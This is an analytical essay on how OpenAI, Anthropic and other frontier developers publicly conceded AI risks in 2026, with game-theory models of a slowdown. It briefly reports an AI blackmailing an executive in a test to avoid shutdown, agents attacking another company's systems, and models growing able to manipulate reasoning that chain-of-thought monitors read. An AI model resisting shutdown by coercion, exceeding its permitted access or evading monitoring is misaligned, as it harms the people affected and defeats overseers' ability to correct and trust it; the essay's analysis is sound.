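# When AI developers admit to taking risks: what they say, why they say it, and whether it earns trust

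## What AI developers have said about their own conduct

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021 and run by chief executive Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, chaired by its co-founder Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI business compete with them.

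For several years the heads of AI companies have warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, while continuing to build it. In 2026 some of them began to talk about the companies as well as the technology. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no laboratory had good enough safety methods to continue at full speed for much longer. Anthropic's chief executive listed AI companies among the dangers. Several leaders asked governments to limit the companies. Some of these statements concede a great deal and others almost nothing, and the same person often makes both kinds in the same essay.

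### The statements, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of scientists signed it. The signatories did not name any company or propose any rules.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published on 26 January, was much longer and more specific. It set out what could go wrong with "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at once. He discussed risks from the AI systems themselves, from individuals who might use them to make biological weapons, and from governments that might use them to entrench a dictatorship. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain*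 (2026) picked out the same day, he wrote that it was "somewhat awkward" to say so as a chief executive, but "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". AI companies control the data centres, train the models and know best how to use them. Some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle indoctrinate through their products.

Amodei therefore wanted the public to watch AI companies closely. He argued that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is probably inadequate for this. Companies, he suggested, might publicly promise not to do certain things, such as privately stockpiling military hardware or using their products as propaganda for themselves. He also said that, with trillions of dollars a year at stake, AI is "such a glittering prize" that societies struggle to limit it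 at all. Even so, in January he asked governments only for "limited rules" for the time being, and thought anything heavier should wait for stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". He sounded less patient by June, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. A day later the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported 1,224 signatures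 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. By 2 August the software developer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Pachocki followed on 6 September with his own essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), in which he called for "extreme caution" and wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Six days later Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), urged the whole industry to slow down, partly because AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Altman agreed within hours, as VandeHei and Allen recount in *AI leaders beg* (2026), and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction.

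On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, leaders of three AI companies called for new controls on AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo proposing shared limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each further step. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Comparing these texts for Axios, VandeHei and Allen concluded that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control what they are making.

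### Five kinds of statement

That conclusion may capture the mood, but it doesn't appear in any of the passages that VandeHei and Allen quote. Their headline describes the AI leaders as begging the public to stop them, but in an essay published the same day, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". Sorting developers' statements into five kinds helps show what they have actually conceded.

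A *warning* is a statement that AI is dangerous no matter who builds it. Clear examples are the 2023 sentence and the line in Altman and Brockman's memo that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Any rival could sign either statement unchanged, and rivals did sign the 2023 sentence.

An *admission* is a statement by a developer that its own conduct is riskier than it should be. Clear examples are scarce. One of the better ones is in the November essay, where Amodei writes that a safety-minded company in the lead can pull its rivals towards better practice, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension and has "surely done so imperfectly and made many mistakes". He does not list the mistakes there, and he immediately says that the record supports the strategy.

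An *incident disclosure* is a developer's report of a particular failure in its own systems or work. Anthropic made one when it reported that Claude, during a test, had blackmailed an executive to escape a shutdown. In September, Amodei warned about an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because that was a rival's accident, he made a disclosure only when he added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

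A *request for restraint* is a developer's appeal to governments or rivals to limit what it and others may do. In January Amodei urged the United States not to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and called this perhaps the most important single action available. This appeal does not count, because such a ban would restrain Chinese developers but not Anthropic. The law he outlined in November qualifies because Anthropic would have to obey it. The July letter is a borderline case because its signatories asked for tools that would make slowing possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

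A *conditional promise* is a promise to stop or slow down if something happens. Its value depends on what the condition is and who decides whether it has been met. In November Amodei wrote that he thinks AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is a belief held inside Anthropic, which outsiders cannot observe. It is also very hard to meet, because Anthropic's leaders could decide that their present methods are inadequate and still think that safe AI is possible in principle. The promise would not then require them to do anything.

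Some of the most striking sentences fit two kinds. Amodei's line about AI companies as a tier of risk is a warning, with a mild request for restraint. It also sounds like an admission because he runs one of these companies, but he bases it on the power they hold and what they could do with it, and does not suggest that Anthropic has abused that power.

The September essay is harder to classify, but it is probably best described as a request for restraint with an admission that the reader has to infer. Near the start, Amodei writes that building AI "too fast is reckless", and a little later he writes "We must slow the pace". Together, these statements imply that the industry, including Anthropic, is moving too fast or is about to, which would be reckless by his own description. He does not draw that conclusion, and between the two statements he writes that Anthropic has tried to put caution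 before speed.

### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki's essay contains all five kinds, and it is unusually informative because he explains in technical terms where OpenAI's methods fall short. He describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. This includes pursuing the goal that people set it, but he considers it more important in the long run that the AI hold values that carry over to situations unlike anything in its training, including when it believes nobody is watching.

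Developers have two main ways of instilling such values, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each. The first is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, usually with another AI grading the model's actions against a written specification. This can work very well on average, but it depends on how many situations the training covered. He writes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The second is to draw on the human text from which the model first learned and steer the model towards the well-behaved part of it. This may not survive further training, because a model that has to achieve very hard objectives can learn to reason in a motivated way, adjusting its good-sounding thoughts until they permit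 whatever achieves the goal.

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how trained values generalise, so OpenAI relies heavily on checking its models. Its main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer and looking for signs of trouble. If training judges only the outcome and not the steps, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of them. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much more capable without any written reasoning.

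The essay's most specific concession is that OpenAI's main way of checking its models is losing reliability as the models improve. Pachocki also writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and he hopes new techniques can restore some of the reliability that monitoring has lost. But he doubts that progress in alignment will sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

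Pachocki makes his broadest concession at the end. He believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", where scaling means training with ever more computing power. This includes OpenAI but doesn't single it out, and it doesn't rule out scaling at any lower speed. "For much longer" places the problem in the near future without giving a date, so, read literally, the statement allows that full speed in September 2026 might still have been responsible.

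A passage in the middle comes closer to an admission about the present. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He stresses that he is not calling a great acceleration of the field "the right collective action". This is weaker than it first sounds, because he declines to endorse the race but does not condemn it. Still, OpenAI's chief scientist is saying that the company does something for competitive reasons that he will not recommend to the field as a whole.

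In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary that borrows Pachocki's title, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Pachocki's candour but challenged OpenAI's priorities. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, but does not prioritise this because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. Mowshowitz argues that developers can therefore steer what their models become good at, and that OpenAI is not trying to steer away from self-improvement. He would prefer models that were worse at self-improvement and better at mathematics or medicine. Pachocki's essay partly answers this objection. It links past advances in alignment to general progress, since chain-of-thought monitoring only became possible once there were reasoning models, and Pachocki expects automated research to produce the next advances. The dispute is over whether the same research programme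 can improve safety faster than it increases danger, and Pachocki himself is not confident that it can.

The promises are weaker than the concessions. Pachocki judges the labs in his own name, but he promises on OpenAI's behalf that it will keep looking for technical solutions, build defensive systems, and "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". "Unilaterally" means that OpenAI would not wait for its rivals, which makes the promise stronger, but much of that strength is lost because "as needed" comes with no threshold, measurement or outside judge. For now, OpenAI decides what is needed. Pachocki would like all three to exist, and he asks for voluntary policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to grow into mandatory safety bars that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

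### The constitution and the "wiser" civilization

Anthropic made a comparable concession in a document written primarily for its own AI model, Claude, to read. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), dated 21 January 2026, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. The part about Claude's wellbeing says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure, and closer attention to whether AI systems have interests that count morally. Anthropic is betting that it does more good by taking part than by abstaining. Competition, limited time and resources, and immature science therefore shape the company's efforts to do right by Claude and by the rest of the world. The document adds, "We take full responsibility for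 our actions regardless." It also apologises to Claude for any costs to which Anthropic is contributing unnecessarily, in case Claude is a being that can suffer them.

This is an admission of recklessness only if Anthropic is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Early in the document, Askell and colleagues write that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history, which plainly shows that Anthropic is conscious of the risk and comes close to conceding that it is substantial. But they dispute that running the risk is unjustifiable. They argue that if powerful AI is coming in any case, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others, and they call this a "calculated bet". They can also point to the rest of the document, which is largely an attempt to make Claude safe, as evidence that they are not disregarding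 the risk.

As worded, the passage mostly describes a bad situation. The sentence is about a civilization, and the passage then compares Anthropic with an idealised actor in an idealised world. Every company falls short of that standard, and a company can fall short without doing anything wrong.

Anthropic does more here than complain about its circumstances. It takes full responsibility "regardless", so it does not use the environment as an excuse. It also apologises for what it may be adding "unnecessarily", which allows that some of the harm could be its own doing, though it does not say that any of it is. A critic who accuses Anthropic of recklessness can cite this passage as proof that the company knew what it was doing. The critic would still have to show that the bet is a bad one, which depends mainly on whether powerful AI would arrive just as soon without Anthropic. Amodei's later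 remark that being ahead accelerates the field is evidence for the critic's side.

### Putting a number on the risk

Pachocki's essay gives no probability of disaster, and the constitution apologises for costs without measuring them. In 2023, people debating AI safety online suggested that each company fill this kind of gap by keeping a public page of its leaders' estimates. The page would give the probability that AI kills more than a billion people and, separately, the probability that a system from that company does so within the next five years. It would distinguish an AI takeover from terrorists using AI, and it would give precise meanings for words such as "catastrophe", which companies use freely and seldom define. The point was to bring disagreements into the open, so an optimistic company could meet the request as easily as a pessimistic one.

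Under a more demanding version, each company would say that it was building something dangerous, give its specific reasons for doing so anyway, and name the observations that would make it stop. Such a statement amounts to a conditional promise that specifies its condition, unlike the promises of 2026.

The main objection was that a company might lose customers and attract regulators if it said its own product had a ten per cent chance of killing a billion people, while a rival that dismissed the subject would avoid both. Companies could avoid this disadvantage by publishing their estimates at the same time, though competition law might prevent it. Others doubted that disclosure would do a company much harm, because chief executives had already given alarming figures in interviews and their firms had not visibly suffered for it.

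The idea is valuable because the figure would be company-specific, and a developer that gives a probability for its own systems comes close to an admission, whereas a probability for AI in general is only a warning. The figures that have since come from Anthropic are individuals' estimates for AI in general. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile commentary on the company, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned shortly before Amodei's September essay, saying that those who make AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above ten per cent within ten years. In Trent's account, neither said how much of that danger comes from Anthropic. Amodei himself forecast in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents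 might be capable of taking over the internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but he gave no probability.

### How common such statements are

The frontier developers' statements are vague, but they go well beyond what most large companies put on record. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 from the next 900. They searched 539 public documents for 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model made the first classification and people checked the results. Of the top 100 companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the top 1,000 is 62 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 70).

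The companies that did acknowledge risks mostly named familiar ones. Discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluation of human creativity made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, the subject of Amodei's January passage, or the competitive pressure to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which recurs in the statements of that autumn. Yet the 272 experts consulted in a companion study placed both among the most severe risks. Developers of general-purpose AI in the sample did little better, with 15 per cent acknowledging misalignment and 85 per cent acknowledging discrimination.

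The comparison is rough. The sample excludes several leading developers whose shares were not listed, and the researchers searched for documents mainly in January and February 2026, before the July letter. An annual report is also a different kind of document from a chief executive's essay. But Saeri and colleagues applied a generous test, counting any public statement that a risk exists or is relevant, even if the company described no response. They did not count admissions separately, and admissions in the strict sense are very likely even rarer.

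## Why a company might ask to be restrained instead of stopping

A frontier developer that thinks its industry is moving too fast could slow down without anyone's permission. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky making this point about the July letter on pacing. "It is their company," he wrote. "They could just stop." The criticism is pointed because Amodei and other signatories help set the pace.

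Developers argue, roughly, that rivals will keep going whatever any one company does, and that slowing down alone achieves little. They also say that a careful company lowers the total risk by being among those who build AI. They conclude that the law should make everyone slow down together. The argument is respectable, but parts of it rest on quantities that nobody has measured.

### The July letter

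*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprinted the letter in full and admired its drafting. The letter asked for the means to slow down later, so it could win over people who doubted that the time to slow down had come. OpenAI endorsed it on the same terms, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording,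 so the letter came partly from the company as well as from its employees.

On the evening of publication, Andrew Trask counted 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8 per cent of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind (1.9 per cent). He used headcounts from LinkedIn to estimate the percentages. Senior researchers signed at much higher rates, but their signatures did not commit their employers. The Next Web reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

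Mowshowitz collected the reasons several signatories gave. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition rewards whichever company or country moves fastest and accepts the most risk. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally, so survival depends on coordinating. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

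Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, found the letter too soft. He said experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Asking for the option to slow down later makes sense if the danger is moderate or some way off, but it would be a very odd request if Soares is right.

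### How taking part could make AI safer

Amodei gives the fullest defence of staying in the business. In his November essay, he recalls that when he entered the field, people thought building AI was like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He disagreed because developers can change the odds by choosing how carefully to train a model, how hard to test its safeguards, how closely to study its inner workings, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. If those choices matter a great deal, then it also matters who makes them.

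A careful developer can also supply defences against a careless one. Pachocki calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects defenders to need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. But he says this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

Amodei's more distinctive claim is that a careful company improves its rivals' practices. He calls this the "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market-like forces spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He describes this happening through recruitment. When a few candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then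 take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

This is Amodei's own recollection, and the essay calls the practice only "X" when explaining the mechanism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the dynamic is usually good. But he notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise X whether or not they care about it, so rivals may get a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

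In a better documented case, Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. Within hours Altman, who runs a rival company, called it a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same". The blogger Reece (2026) quoted his reply that day in *Pacing the frontier*. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a rival would copy a slowdown.

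Amodei also wants to continue because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the September essay, he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Competition is a reason for all developers to slow down together, but it doesn't justify rejecting a halt that everyone would observe. Amodei bases his preference for pacing over such a halt on AI's benefits and on his belief that careful developers can make it safe.

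### Why slowing alone might achieve little

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. They wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but did not propose that Anthropic begin one. A single lab could pause immediately, they wrote in a passage quoted by *What's Happening Now*, but this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, because another company would take the lead and there would still be no wider deliberation about what to do.

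They therefore wanted labs to be able to check that rivals abroad had slowed or stopped. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* explains their worry that, without such checks, a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up and a bad actor jump ahead in secret.

The claim about the front-runner is true only of a long pause. A company that leads by four months can lose three and still lead. The same holds for countries, as Amodei seems to accept. In Mowshowitz's account of the November essay, Amodei says that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Under this argument, then, a leader can slow down alone by roughly the length of its lead. How much that would help depends on what safety researchers could do with the time.

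Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from today's models what can go wrong, and he now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

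Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a year or two is far too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would require an international agreement. Amodei and Lifland agree that time is valuable, and much of their disagreement about policy comes from different views of how much time alignment needs.

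### What the law would do

Amodei's September plan had three steps, though he did not insist on their order. First, companies would let in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

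The second step is hard for companies to take on their own because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised the antitrust problem when he signed the July letter, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. OpenAI had gone further in a June report, published the day before Anthropic's, where it said that no single lab, company or special interest group should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules.

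Amodei's November outline for a law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of its successors. The government could also block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States could go further than the federal law, and companies that complied could still be sued.

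These would be real constraints, but the speed limit is mild. Lifland modelled a waiting period of this length starting in January 2027, and generously assumed that it would apply to every improvement in a model. He estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with high uncertainty. He considers the waiting period a good first step and would lengthen it.

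AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a stronger measure. The government could require each company to spend set shares of its computing power on serving customers and on safety research, leaving the rest for making models more capable. If the share for customers reached 100 per cent, frontier training would stop. Companies could still earn revenue, which removes one of the usual objections to slowing down, but they might prepare training data to use once the rule ended.

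### A two-company model

A simple game theory model shows how a company can sincerely want a law against its own conduct. Two equally capable companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B, counting profit, influence and safety together.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
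| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI labs in July.

Now suppose a government imposes a penalty *p* on any company that races. Against a slow rival, racing brings 4 − *p* and slowing brings 3. Against a racing rival, racing brings 1 − *p* and slowing brings 0. Slowing is better in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a company that raced alone would get 2.5 instead of 3, so both companies slow down, get 3 each and pay no penalty. Without the penalty, both would race and get 1 each, so each has a reason to ask the government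 for it. This is the developers' best answer to Sinofsky, because a company in this position gains from a law that stops everyone but would lose by stopping alone.

The threat only works if the government can catch offenders. If inspectors detect racing half the time, the penalty has to exceed 2 for the expected penalty to exceed 1. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors are there because governments require them, and that such monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. The model supports the second point, since racing remains the best reply when the penalty is zero, even if detection is perfect.

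The law also has to cover both companies. If it covers only A, then A slows down, B races, and A gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it gets without a law. An American developer could sincerely want an American law and still fear it if Chinese rivals were close behind.

The table includes only the two companies, not the public. Two airlines could draw the same table to support a ban on cheap tickets, which would help them but make their passengers pay more. This is one reason critics suspect regulatory capture, and Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. The companies' preference for mutual restraint doesn't show that AI endangers the public, so the case for a law has to rest on separate evidence of that danger.

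### When assurance would be enough

The 4 in the table reflects an assumption that each company would most like to race while its rival holds back. Someone who believed the warnings might not want that, since there is little benefit in winning a race to build something uncontrollable. Pachocki writes that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

Suppose, then, that racing alone is worth only 2 and the other numbers stay the same. If B slows, A now does better by slowing too (3 against 2). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0). Each company does best by matching the other, so both slowing and both racing are stable. The companies may get stuck racing, which is worse for both, merely because neither trusts the other to slow.

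We can calculate how much trust they need. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing gives A an average of 3*q*, while racing gives 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so slowing is better when *q* is above one half. In this version, nobody has to punish a company for racing. Each company needs only convincing evidence that the other is likely to slow, which mutual inspection might provide. A law could help make the inspections trustworthy, but the companies would not need one to change their incentives. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, described similar research from MIT and Columbia, which found that rival AI firms could slow down if they had trust and transparency.

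The developers' statements fit both versions. Clark and Favaro emphasize checking what rivals are doing, which suits companies that need assurance. Wolfe describes competition as rewarding whoever accepts the most risk, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. A company may also think that it would keep to a slowdown but its rival would cheat. The rival presumably thinks the same, so each would want a law to bind the other.

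A company that only needs assurance that its competitors would stop too could state its position much more clearly than any of these statements do. It could publish exactly which work it would stop once named competitors verifiably stopped theirs. If they refused, it would have lost nothing. Competition law might complicate such an offer, but the company could ask the government for an exemption, which is a smaller request than a regulatory regime.

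### "Better us than them"

None of this explains why a careful company should compete to develop AI at all. The usual explanation is that a worse company would otherwise take its place. We can use simple arithmetic to work out what that claim requires.

Let *r_o* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds the decisive AI systems, and *r_u* the risk if the careful company builds them. Let *s* be the chance that by staying in the race the company displaces the rival. And let *a* be the risk that the company adds by speeding up the whole field. If it leaves, the risk is *r_o*. If it stays, the risk is *s* × *r_u* + (1 − *s*) × *r_o* + *a*. Staying lowers the risk only if

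*s*(*r_o* − *r_u*) > *a*.

Suppose a rival poses a 20 per cent risk, and a careful company poses a 10 per cent risk and has a 30 per cent chance of displacing the rival. The chance of displacement lowers the total risk by 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. If the company's presence also adds 2 points by speeding up the field, the total falls from 20 to 19 per cent. If it adds 4, the total rises to 21 per cent, even though the company is half as dangerous as its rival.

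These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, so *a* is above zero for a leading company, but he does not say by how much. As for *r_u*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said in September that the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his comment alongside Jacob Coxon's harsher verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Anthropic might still be much safer than its rivals. But if no lab has a plan for superintelligence, they may differ little on the risk that matters most. If *r_u* rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the break-even point drops to 1.5 points.

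The formula so far understates Amodei's case because it omits the race to the top. Suppose the company's example lowers its rivals' risk by *d* percentage points. That helps whenever a rival builds the decisive systems, so the condition becomes *s*(*r_o* − *r_u*) + (1 − *s*)*d* > *a*. If *d* is 2 points, the left side grows from 3 points to 4.4, so a modest influence on rivals can make the case for staying much stronger.

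It is less clear that the company has to lead. Amodei says the race to the top works better from the front, but he admits in a footnote that it works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic can pull others upward from second place, it could avoid some of the acceleration that comes with being first. Suppose second place cuts *s* to 0.1 and *d* to 1.5. The left side is then 2.35 points, so the company gives up about 2 points of benefit. It should still prefer second place if that reduces *a* by more than it gives up. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's present standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, pulling others up to them would achieve little.

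The formula also applies to Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If nobody can build it safely, the careful company has little advantage over its rivals and no good example to set, so the left side shrinks towards zero and the company should stop. But by the same reasoning, it should leave the race much sooner, as soon as the benefits of staying fall below *a*. Amodei's promise does not cover this case, which is more likely and could arise while safe AI was still possible and Anthropic was still the safest company.

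### Everyone's own safest company

Any developer can consider itself the careful company. If two companies each estimate their own risk at 10 per cent and the other's at 20, at least one of them is wrong. If the true figure is 15 per cent for both, neither makes the world safer by displacing the other, and both speed up the field.

Something like this may already have happened. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, because its leaders believed they could influence the impact of advanced AI only from the frontier. Amodei later left OpenAI because, according to Lawfare, he feared that it did not take the downsides seriously enough. He then co-founded Anthropic on similar reasoning, and the two companies are now racing each other.

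A company can reply that it doesn't have to be the safest in the world, only safer than whichever company would take its place. Several developers could truthfully say they are safer than a reckless competitor. But Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, so comparing Anthropic with the most careless lab tells us little about what would happen if Anthropic fell behind.

Another difficulty is that the companies themselves create the pressure. The signatories of the July letter described intense competition as if it were an outside force, but their employers are the competitors. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to superintelligence while also racing to the top, Anthropic induces others to do both. A defender can fairly answer that the other companies would race anyway, and that Anthropic cannot now undo its founding. But if Anthropic releases a model and OpenAI brings forward its own in response,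 the extra speed should count towards Anthropic's *a*. A company that treats its rivals' pace as fixed leaves out the part it causes. Even when the sum comes out in a company's favour, the formula cannot settle the moral question of whether it may impose such a risk on other people.

### A reply from China

Three days after Pachocki's essay appeared, the Chinese business site Huxiu republished a commentary on it from the WeChat account Dixian Siwei. Huxiu's title, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), means roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us". The commentator points out that Pachocki wants to train smarter models quickly for defence and also wants the field to slow down. The commentator argues that when someone says both that he must be the fastest and that everyone should go slower, only the first demand can take effect.

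This was largely true in September 2026. OpenAI could act on the first half by itself, but the second depended on governments and competitors. Pachocki's defenders can reply that this is why he asked for mandatory safety bars. He also expected OpenAI to hold back unilaterally "as needed", so his position was not quite that OpenAI must be fastest in all circumstances. Still, the remark explains why a plea for restraint can sound hollow to a competitor. Until somebody enacts the second half, the speaker acts the same way as a company that wants no restraint.

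The commentator's other main objection is that a slowdown would be an "asymmetric brake". The companies calling for one have the most computing power, capital and software, so going slowly would protect their lead and mean that followers never catch up. International coordination would become a barrier to entry, and mandatory standards would fix the existing ranking in law, much as export licences have done in the chip industry. The commentator adds that Pachocki may be entirely sincere, but that the effect would be the same.

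In the two-company table, this amounts to denying that mutual slowing is worth 3 to both sides. If the follower values a frozen ranking at 0.5, it prefers mutual racing, which is worth 1, and won't agree to slow down. Amodei's plan gives it little more reason to agree, because he wants cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A follower might accept second place if it feared a catastrophe as much as the leaders say they do. This commentator does not, and regards the fear of runaway creations as a Western storytelling habit that runs from *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* to Skynet. The commentator advises China to keep its own rhythm and treat safety as a capability rather than a brake.

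The republished commentary nearly mirrors what the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the day before, though a single commentary is not Chinese policy. Axios quotes him as saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Each side can cite the other as proof that rivals will continue. That makes the developers' opening premise more plausible, but it also suggests that statements like these help make it true.

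### Whether one company's restraint could move others

Amodei's theory of the race to the top is in tension with Anthropic's claim that a unilateral pause would mainly change who is in front. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they might copy its restraint too. The most likely reply is that rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice. A company that hosts an embedded evaluator gives up some privacy and staff time, but one that slows down could lose the lead. Rivals have little reason to copy a slowdown if they gain by continuing.

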